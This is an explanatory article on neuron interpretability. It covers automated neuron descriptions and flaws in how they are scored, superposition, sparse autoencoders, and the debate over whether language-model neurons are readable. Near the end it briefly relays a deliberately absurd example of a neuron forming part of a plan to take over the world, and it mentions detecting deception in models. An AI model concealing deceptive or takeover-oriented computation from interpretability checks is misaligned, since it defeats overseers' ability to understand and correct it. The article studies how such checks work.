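A single label is often too simple to describe a neuron. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) combined labels with AND, OR and NOT. For one channel, the single label "bullring" had an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten labels raised this to 0.17 and showed that the channel responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Formulas of up to ten labels raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Some increase was inevitable, since the search could always keep the shorter formula. The search also considered only a few promising formulas at each step, a limitation that *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) removes.

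The formulas still depend on the available labels. One channel got "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because it responded to vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) therefore introduces MILAN, a method that writes free text. It starts from the 15 images that activate a neuron most and looks for the description d with the highest value of

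log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here E is the set of highlighted image regions, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe those regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d regardless of the neuron. The second term, with λ = 0.2, favours specific descriptions. Suppose p(d | E) is 0.10 and p(d) is 0.05 for "animals", while the values for "grass near animals" are 0.08 and 0.0005. An ordinary captioning model would choose "animals", but MILAN chooses "grass near animals", which scores −1.01 compared with −1.70 for "animals".

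MILAN learned these probabilities from about 60,000 human descriptions. On networks it wasn't trained on, its descriptions were closer to people's than Network Dissection's labels were. But it made some odd mistakes, such as describing brass instruments as noodle dishes.

### Explaining, simulating and correlating

Text has no equivalent of Broden's labelled pixels for most of the things a neuron might respond to. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), replaces the labels with a language model. The researchers used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and then to test the descriptions:

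1. They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts, according to a summary by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-4 received examples from the 20 texts that activated the neuron most, with the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description.
2. A separate run of GPT-4, the simulator, received only the description and some texts, and estimated the activation at each token. The estimate is an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulator gives each one. If it gives 8 a probability of 0.7 and 9 a probability of 0.3, the estimate is 8.3.
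3. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true and simulated activations, over all tokens.

Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2. The table gives the scores of four possible simulations.

| Simulated activations | Errors | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 9, 0 | misses the weak firing and adds a false one | 0.95 |
| 0, 2, 18, 0 | the same, with every value doubled | 0.95 |
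| 0, 0, 8, 0 | misses the weak firing | 0.97 |
| 0, 0, 0, 2 | misses the strong firing | −0.09 |

In the first row, both lists average 2.5. Multiplying each true value's deviation from the average by the matching simulated deviation and adding up the products gives 47. The squared deviations add up to 43 for the true values and 57 for the simulated ones, so the correlation is 47 / √(43 × 57) = 0.95. The strong firing contributes 35.75 of the 47, so a description that covers only a neuron's strongest activations can score very well.

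GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons, but most descriptions scored poorly, with an average of 0.151. In most layers, the scores clustered near zero. More than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI notes that most of these were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4.

The neurons themselves may have been part of the problem. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions in activation space that were easy to describe. In layer 10, these directions averaged a score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours the directions, though, because the search optimised them for this score.

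Correlation doesn't show whether the simulation's errors matter to the model. For that, the researchers proposed an ablation score:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is the average change in the model's output probabilities when the simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones. D(mean) is the same average change when the neuron's mean activation replaces them. If these are 0.005 and 0.02, the score is 0.75. Computing this score requires extra runs of the model for every neuron, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

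### High scores for wrong descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treated each description as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the description covers and nothing else. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8 (the top 0.6%). For each neuron, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing things the description covered, and the researchers searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron.

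The neurons fired on 64% of the examples that their descriptions covered (the precision), and the descriptions covered 50% of the firings (the recall). One neuron described as responding to four-digit years fired on 1959 but not on 2003. The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero as a firing. By the same standard, the description "chess" would have a recall of only 14% for the chess neuron, even though it describes the strongest activations perfectly. Still, anyone who took these descriptions literally would often be wrong about when a neuron fires.

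Huang and colleagues also showed how a wrong description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring set contains the five texts with the strongest activations and five random ones. The test can reveal the mistake only if at least one of the random texts contains "2001". If 1 text in 1,000 contains it, the chance of this is about 0.5%.

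Vague wording makes the descriptions harder to test. More than 30% of them contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. Huang and colleagues suggested using a formal language instead, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes units in a structured language of this kind.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions could identify neurons that affect the model's output. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model continues with 2024. If some neurons carry the year, patching in their activations from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, times and places. Except for numbers, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen because they fired on the relevant words had a much larger effect,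 so the model contained suitable neurons that the descriptions missed.

This standard is higher than the one Bills and colleagues claimed to meet, since they set out to describe only what activates a neuron. Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. Arora and colleagues later found a neuron in Llama that could switch the answer from a capital to its state, so that result doesn't hold for every model and task.

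### Describing every neuron in Llama

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce improved the descriptions mainly by generating many candidates and keeping the best. They drew the strongest examples for each pole from chat logs and web pages. They also got better descriptions by putting brackets around the most active tokens instead of listing a number for every token.

A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidate descriptions for each pole. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then used each description to simulate the neuron's activations on 25 new texts, 20 with strong activations and 5 chosen at random. The researchers kept the description whose simulated activations correlated best with the real ones. Scores for the same neuron could vary widely. In one example, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list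 of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

The project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. On the 100 neurons that the expert also described, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The expert tried only about three descriptions per neuron, so the automatic method's higher average may come partly from having more attempts.

The fine-tuned simulator also raised the scores. When a larger Llama model without fine-tuning simulated the activations, the averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. Changing the simulator therefore affected the scores much more than changing who wrote the descriptions. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a fine-tuned simulator may learn links between words and activations that a human reader wouldn't make. The rise from the 0.151 reported by Bills and colleagues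 also can't be attributed entirely to better descriptions, because the two projects used different models, texts and simulators.

The improved descriptions still mostly cover strong activations. Transluce's researchers found neurons with descriptions about the Bible that were active on unrelated text. When explaining a single decision, it is therefore worth checking whether the neuron's activation on that input falls in the range the description was based on.

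### Scores that favour broad or narrow descriptions

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use a neuron that fires only on pets to illustrate a common problem. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

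"Animal" gets a perfect recall score because it covers every image that activates the neuron. Asking people whether a description fits the strongest examples measures recall, so it can't detect a description that is too broad. Precision can't detect one that is too narrow, so it gives "dog" a perfect score. Only IoU scores "pet" above both "animal" and "dog".

The researchers turned this into two tests for 18 metrics. Both tests start with a correct description and the list of inputs it covers. The first removes a random half of those inputs to make the description too narrow, and the second adds an equal number of random other inputs to make it too broad. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. The table shows the share of neurons whose score fell, averaged over vision and language models.

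| Metric | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, random inputs only | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

Correlation works well on a random sample, but it often fails to detect that a description is too broad when half the sample consists of the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. This is because the small random part rarely includes the extra cases that a broad description covers, such as "2001". Bills and colleagues sampled this way for the scores that Huang and colleagues examined, and Choi and colleagues used an even larger share of strong inputs.

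Many of the other failures occur because neurons fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires on 1 input in 1,000, and a description covers those inputs plus an equal number of others. Compared with a perfect description, its accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.9%, but its IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

Random sampling takes a lot of computation for the same reason. The Qwen feature that was active on 0.013% of tokens would fire about once in 10,000 random tokens, so a reliable correlation needs a very large sample. Researchers who lack the compute for this sometimes ask a model to write inputs that match the description, then check whether those inputs activate the neuron. MAIA, an AI agent that tests its guesses about image neurons by generating and editing pictures, and SASC, a method for describing units that respond to text, were both evaluated this way. Both evaluations compare the average activation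 on matching inputs with that on other inputs, which often fails to detect that a description is too narrow. If the pet neuron were described as responding to dogs, generated examples of dogs would activate it strongly, but the comparison would not show that cats do too.

For this reason, *Semantic Regexes* reports tests on both inputs generated from the description, which expose descriptions that are too broad, and known activating examples, which expose those that are too narrow. Correlation with simulated activations remains common, for example in *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several cooperating models to describe polysemantic neurons. Knowing how the test inputs were chosen is important for interpreting such a score.

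### Scores that depend on how the test is built

Even a metric that passes both tests may give a different score when someone repeats the procedure. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this for sparse autoencoder features in two language models. Besides simulation, they tested detection, in which a model judges whether a text activates the feature, and fuzzing, in which it judges whether marked tokens fit the description. They summarised the reliability of each as

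ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

where the variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when the procedure is repeated under different conditions. An ICC of 1 means that the scores depend only on the feature. A value near 0 (estimates can fall slightly below it) means that they reveal almost nothing stable about it. These are the results for Pythia-160M, the smaller model:

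| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Rewording a description barely affected its simulation score, but drawing new examples almost completely changed which features scored well. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. Average scores were much steadier, so one feature's score is weaker evidence than an average over hundreds. Some variation between corpora may be real, since a feature can be specific to one kind of text, but that doesn't explain the differences between draws from the same corpus.

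A scorer may also do well without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Each activating example was a window of 17 tokens, usually centred on the token with the strongest activation. Answering "yes" whenever the centre token was marked gave an accuracy of 0.979, averaged over activating and non-activating examples, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, but a rule based only on the number of marks, which is less sensitive to the reconstruction, still reached 0.969.

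The tests of Bills and colleagues have a similar flaw. Suppose a strong text has activations of 0, 0, 8 and 0, and a random text has four zeros. Predicting 1 for every token in the strong text and 0 throughout the random one gives a correlation of 0.38 without identifying which token matters. The published files list the five strongest texts first. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen found that predicting activity throughout those five texts gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

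The descriptions may still be useful, and the language models may not have exploited these shortcuts. Chen found little sign that the models followed the centre token when it conflicted with the answer, though few examples could test this. On natural text cut at random points, one commercial model scored 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them among the features. Shuffling is a useful control, much like randomising the weights to test a heat map. Chen also recommends reporting the best score a rule can reach without the description.

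### What a neuron contributes to the output

A description can predict a neuron's activations perfectly and still give the wrong idea of its role. For h2 in the alarm network, "both detectors sense smoke" would have a correlation of 1, but it omits the fact that h2 lowers the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The description "full stops" fits both cases, but ablating the neuron would have different effects in each.

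One remedy is to describe a neuron's inputs and outputs separately. *ADAG* (2026) uses one prompt to describe the text that activates a neuron and another to describe the continuations it affects. For the second description, the describing model receives possible next tokens with scores from −10 (suppressed by the neuron) to 10 (promoted). Because the scores come from a particular set of prompts, this approach is well suited to explaining a decision on a similar prompt. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) finds that combining input-based and output-based descriptions gives the best results on both input and output tests.

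A neuron can also be described from its weights. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) does this with a method called ROTATE, which starts with the neuron's gate weights and its output vector. Multiplying either by the model's final matrix gives a score for every token, but for a polysemantic neuron the top tokens can be a confusing mixture. ROTATE therefore searches for a nearby direction in which a few tokens stand out sharply from the rest, then excludes those tokens and repeats the search, up to 50 times for each vector. A language model describes each direction from its top tokens and some example texts, and the researchers combine these descriptions into one for the whole neuron.

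In direct comparisons, these descriptions won two to three times as often as descriptions based on the strongest examples, including those made with the method of Choi and colleagues. The main tests covered 100 neurons in each of two layers in Llama and Gemma. The researchers chose layers whose weights were easiest to relate to tokens, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere, particularly in early layers of Llama. An output vector also leaves out effects that pass through later neurons, so finding those still requires ablation or patching.

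## Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

Some neurons are hard to describe because the things that activate them most strongly seem to have nothing in common. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so unrelated features share neurons. The main alternative is that the things do have something in common that people have failed to spot. If unrelated features do share neurons, anyone explaining a network's decision may need a second network to separate the features before single neurons make sense. Otherwise, better tools and closer attention may be enough.

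### The cat and car neuron

The best-known example is channel 4e:55 in InceptionV1, the image classifier used in much of the work on feature visualisation. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported that the channel responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

A neuron like this makes attribution scores harder to use. If neuron 4e:55 has a high score for a photograph that the network labelled "tabby cat", the score doesn't show whether the neuron was acting as evidence of a cat or of something that cats share with cars. Ablation doesn't show this either, because it removes the whole activation, whatever it stands for. To find out, the user has to check which other neurons were active and how later layers combined them.

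*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of neurons that otherwise detected dogs. The researchers thought the network was storing "car" across the whole set, in a pattern that later neurons could detect and turn back into "car". They called this superposition. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now says that they misread both examples. By then superposition had become the leading explanation, and the theory behind it doesn't depend on InceptionV1.

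### How three features fit into two units

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, worked out the theory in very small networks. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains one of the simplest cases, in which two units hold three concepts. Suppose a network has to pass three features, A, B and C, through two units and recover them on the other side. It can give each feature a direction, with 120 degrees between any two:

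A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The values of the two units, h, are the sum of the directions of the active features. To read a feature back, the network multiplies h by that feature's direction entry by entry, adds the products and applies ReLU. For A, this is ReLU(A·h).

| Active features | Values of the two units | A·h, B·h, C·h | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
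| B | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, because its interference with the other two is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are active, the network recovers each at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the output is the same as for an empty input.

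The first unit has a value of 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so it responds to all three. If the features were cats, cars and trumpets, the mixture would puzzle someone studying this unit alone, and looking for a similarity between them wouldn't explain it. They share the unit only because the network has too few units to give each feature its own.

Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is active, with a value of 1, with probability p, independently of the others. A network that gives A and B a unit each and drops C makes an error of 1 whenever C is active, so its average squared error is p. With the directions at 120 degrees, the squared error is 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, which gives an average of

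3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p²(1 + p)

| Chance that each feature is active | Error if C is dropped | Error if all three overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.00015 |

Overlapping is better when p is below about 46%, and its error is about 66 times smaller for features that occur 1% of the time. Most properties a network might need to represent are much rarer than that. For example, few sentences mention trumpets, and very few mention trumpets, cats and cars together.

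A big network can save many more neurons this way. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) describes a code in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs. The code needs sparse features, because a cat on a chair would activate all three neurons and falsely signal bread.

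### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The calculation shows that a network could benefit from superposition, but a polysemantic neuron isn't proof that the network uses it. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways a neuron can become polysemantic. The simplest is that the features don't line up with the neurons. Suppose two units hold only two features, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The directions are at right angles, so the network can recover both features exactly even when they occur together. Each unit responds to both features, although there are enough units for each feature to have its own.

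The second possibility is that a network represents features nonlinearly. For instance, moderate activations of a neuron might represent one thing and high activations another. The third is that combinations of neurons carry information that doesn't divide into separate features. In both cases, trying to find one direction for each feature could fail for reasons other than a lack of space.

The two units in the 120-degree example are also plain sums with no nonlinear function, so their axes have no special status. If we rotate the three directions by 90 degrees, the network works just as well, but the first unit now responds only to B and C. In the hidden layer of an MLP block, the nonlinear function gives the axes a meaning, so a network has some reason to keep features on separate neurons. Superposition has to reduce the error enough to outweigh that reason.

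Researchers can look for superposition in real language models with sparse probing, which trains a classifier to detect a feature from only a few neurons. If one neuron is enough and it rarely fires for anything else, it is a good candidate for a monosemantic neuron. If the classifier needs several neurons, each of which also fires for many other things, the feature may be in superposition. Researchers using this method in 2023 found clear examples of both. As with the sentiment neuron, though, a successful classifier shows only that the neurons carry the information, not that the model uses it.

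### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, the natural response is to search for their directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to do this. It turns a vector of activations h into a longer list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b)

ĥ = W₂f

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ f

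The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each vector with only a few of them. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. In the 120-degree example, an autoencoder that found A, B and C would replace the confusing first unit with three features that each respond to one thing.

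Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) made the case for this approach by training autoencoders on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. The features were easier to interpret than the neurons, and one of them seemed to represent God. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did. For the next two years, much of the field studied autoencoder features instead of neurons.

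One fault of autoencoders is that they don't rebuild the activations accurately. Suppose an autoencoder has found the right three directions and uses the same ones to read features and to rebuild the vector. When A and B are both active, it reads each at 0.5 and rebuilds (0.25, 0.43) instead of (0.5, 0.87). The explanation then leaves out whatever later layers would have done with the missing half.

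Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one point in a language model with the output of one of the best autoencoders then available usually made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing a circuit takes autoencoders at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse. The estimate extrapolates from how models improve with more training. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that it is hard to find the right curve for that improvement in a given model.

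A common measure of the autoencoder's error can make it look small, because it compares the damage to the model's predictions with the damage caused by setting the activations to zero. Suppose the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, is 2.0 normally, 2.5 when the autoencoder's output replaces the activations, and 10 when the activations are set to zero. The autoencoder has then "recovered" 7.5 of the 8-point increase, or 94%, even though an increase from 2.0 to 2.5 is large for a language model.

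A second fault is feature splitting. An autoencoder with a small dictionary may learn a single feature for cities, while one with a larger dictionary learns separate features for European and American cities. Neither is wrong, but the number of features depends on the dictionary size the user chooses. This makes it hard to claim that the autoencoder has found the features the network itself uses.

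Autoencoders applied to transformers with random weights can produce features with automatic description scores similar to those from trained models, although a random network has learned nothing. A heat map that survives the randomisation test fails in the same way. A high description score is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. The result doesn't prove that features from a trained model are meaningless, since even random weights preserve some structure from the text.

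By 2025, enthusiasm for autoencoders had faded. Astral Codex Ten describes teams getting different features from the same model, and features that turned out to be vaguer than their labels. The supposed God feature, for example, might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. In practical tasks such as lie detection, autoencoders generally did no better than simpler methods. Arora and colleagues also found that circuits made of neurons could be as small as circuits made of autoencoder features, which removed one of the main reasons for accepting autoencoders' faults.

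### A second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata's essay goes further and argues that the original evidence for superposition was mistaken. After looking again at the images that activate 4e:55, Cammarata concluded that the neuron detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that pool-table corners and the noses of bullet trains also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron doesn't fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

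The pool table is better evidence that the neuron responds to a shared shape than the cats and cars are. Anyone can find something in common between two groups of images after seeing them, but if the pairing of cats and cars were arbitrary, there would be no reason to expect a pool table to activate the same neuron. The most direct test is to edit the images. If the shared shape is a V, plain V shapes should activate the neuron, and a cat's face should stop activating it once its pointed outline is removed.

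In a passage quoted by thezvi, Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Labels made of nouns don't describe the shared pose. Cammarata suggests asking how you would describe the neuron without listing groups of objects. The same problem arose when Mu and Andreas's method labelled a detector of vertical rails "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because the dataset had no label for rails.

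The circuit from cars to dogs has a different problem, which is that it may lack a step superposition requires. A later neuron has to read the stored feature back, as the ReLU step does in the 120-degree example. Cammarata now says that nothing in InceptionV1 reads the combination of dog neurons that supposedly held "car", and that the circuit was ordinary generalisation. It was also the only example of superposition in *Zoom In*, and Cammarata knows of no second published circuit with the right structure. This weakens the original case considerably, but it doesn't directly address the sparse probing results, which came from language models.

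### Growing a neuron's meaning

Even if 4e:55 detects a V shape, almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture, which made the later layers learn badly, and to weak tools, which made the result look even worse. Retraining the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements, made 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

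Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes, which helps distinguish the two explanations. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated features together, the smallest networks should have the strangest mixtures. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one might have separate neurons for particular kinds of car.

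This is the most convincing part of the argument against superposition in InceptionV1, though it rests on judgements of how easy the neurons are to interpret. It is less clear how far the result extends to language models. An image classifier has to separate a limited set of classes, many of them closely related, so merging similar classes is an easy way to save neurons. A language model also has to handle a huge number of rare names, facts and phrases, and the 120-degree arrangement is most useful under those conditions.

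For language models, Cammarata proposes that most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalisation". During training, a neuron starts responding to new inputs related to the ones it already detects, and later inputs may be related only to these newer ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who didn't see the response to "diy", which connects the other two, would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

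The idea first appeared in a subsection of the 2021 paper on multimodal neurons, before Cammarata had watched neurons develop during training. Watching them provides a way to distinguish the two explanations. Under recursive generalisation, each new meaning should grow out of an existing one, whereas superposition allows a new meaning to appear with no link to the others. Cammarata has since retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the least legible neurons that could be found, and reports that they were gaining reasonable new meanings close to their existing ones.

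A neuron isn't obviously easier to use when its meanings are related. Someone explaining a decision about the phrase "do it yourself" needs to know that the neuron responds to that phrase, and the label "iy" would mislead them as badly as an arbitrary mixture of meanings would. But a user might be able to guess the next meaning in a chain of related ones, whereas knowing nine meanings in an arbitrary grouping doesn't help predict the tenth.

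Cammarata treats superposition as one of five reasons a neuron might look polysemantic. The others are poor tools, poor explanations based on those tools, poor learning by the network, and recursive generalisation. One language-model neuron shows the effect of a poor tool. It responded mainly to the Titanic but also seemed to respond to some unrelated things. Often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding words as context.

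### Comparing 1.7%, 70% and 90%

The estimate that attracted most attention comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, in which about 90% of neuron poles had one main function, often with smaller related uses. About 7% had two related functions, and about 2% to 4% remained unexplained. An OpenAI project started by Cammarata, which described every neuron in GPT-2 XL in 2023, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. As thezvi points out, the 90% and 1.7% figures are not directly comparable.

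Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has re-examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and estimates that about 70% have one main meaning. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Since the neurons are the same as in 2023, the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different standard, or both.

The standard certainly changed. The 1.7% in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* is the share of neurons (5,203 of 307,200) whose descriptions captured more than half of the variance in their activations. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71 between real and simulated activations. The chess neuron from the section on strongest examples would fail this test, because its correlation with chess was only 0.33. But the same neuron could easily count as having one main job under the other standard, since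 all of its strongest activations were on chess tokens.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* finds that researchers use at least five criteria for whether a unit has a single meaning:

- It fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description is enough to explain its behaviour.
- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

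A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, the chess neuron's strongest inputs are coherent, but only 14% of its firings are on chess tokens, so it isn't a reliable detector.

The Qwen figure also counts poles, while the GPT-2 XL figures count neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one main job in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons. Even in those neurons, the two jobs may be unrelated. Counting poles may be right for a gated neuron, because its two poles push the model in opposite directions, but it gives a higher figure than counting the neurons that have one job overall.

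Cammarata acknowledges that the result depends on thresholds. Including weaker activations usually brings in more related subjects. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and the Titanic neuron to other voyages and steam engines. The total also depends on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one function or two. In the small samples that Cammarata studied more closely, judging by strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

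Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important, but put a rough number back into the essay because early reviewers felt lost without one. The essay treats the number as a general indication and says that the reason several things share a neuron matters more than how many neurons pass. That also seems right for explaining a single decision, because a neuron in the 90% may still have been responding to one of its weaker, less typical inputs in that case.

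### Objections and replies

The essay's critics mostly accept that many neurons are more readable than researchers had thought, but they dispute what "readable" means and how much it helps. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks the essay defines too loosely what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

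A loose definition is a serious problem because people are good at finding patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators usually found one even in the top sentences for random directions in BERT. Allowing "related offshoots" lets a label cover even more. An audit therefore needs a control, such as applying the same procedure to random directions or to a mix of examples from two neurons. If the auditor also finds "one main job" in most of those, the 90% reflects the auditor's tendency to find patterns more than how Qwen's neurons behave.

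Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics, the new version makes clear that 4e:55 still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. Both sides can now accept the same description of what activates the neuron, but they still disagree about whether to count it as one meaning or two. For a user, it matters more whether later layers use the neuron as evidence of a shape, a cat or a car, and its top images don't show that.

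Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the leading models' inner workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Both comments appear in Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

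Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. In the alarm network, each neuron has one clear function. Someone could label both neurons correctly and still not know that the network gives the same output for one detector as for two. Whether it does depends on the weights that combine the neurons, and a large language model has billions of weights.

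Nanda has a related concern that a neuron may play a different role when it fires in combination with others. Hindustan Times gives a deliberately absurd example, in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. A user who knows what a neuron usually does can still miss what it does in a rare combination, so it is hard to guarantee that an explanation is complete.

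Cammarata accepts part of this. In the interview that Newsroom America summarises, he said some people had taken his claims too far, that the good news had limits and was not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. But he thinks a network's size can help. As researchers explain more neurons, each new explanation has to fit those around it, much as the solved clues in a crossword limit the remaining answers. Larger models also have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. He therefore suggests understanding a whole network may be easier than looking for one vague concept, such as deception, among unexplained neurons. The boldest version of this view is that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, which the essay labels highly speculative.

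*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) suggests that size also makes the task harder. The study tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it set all but the most active neurons on each token to zero, and found how many it had to keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the increase in an earlier test by Tigges and colleagues. The table shows the results for the four families of dense models, which use all of their neurons on every token.

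| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B, 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

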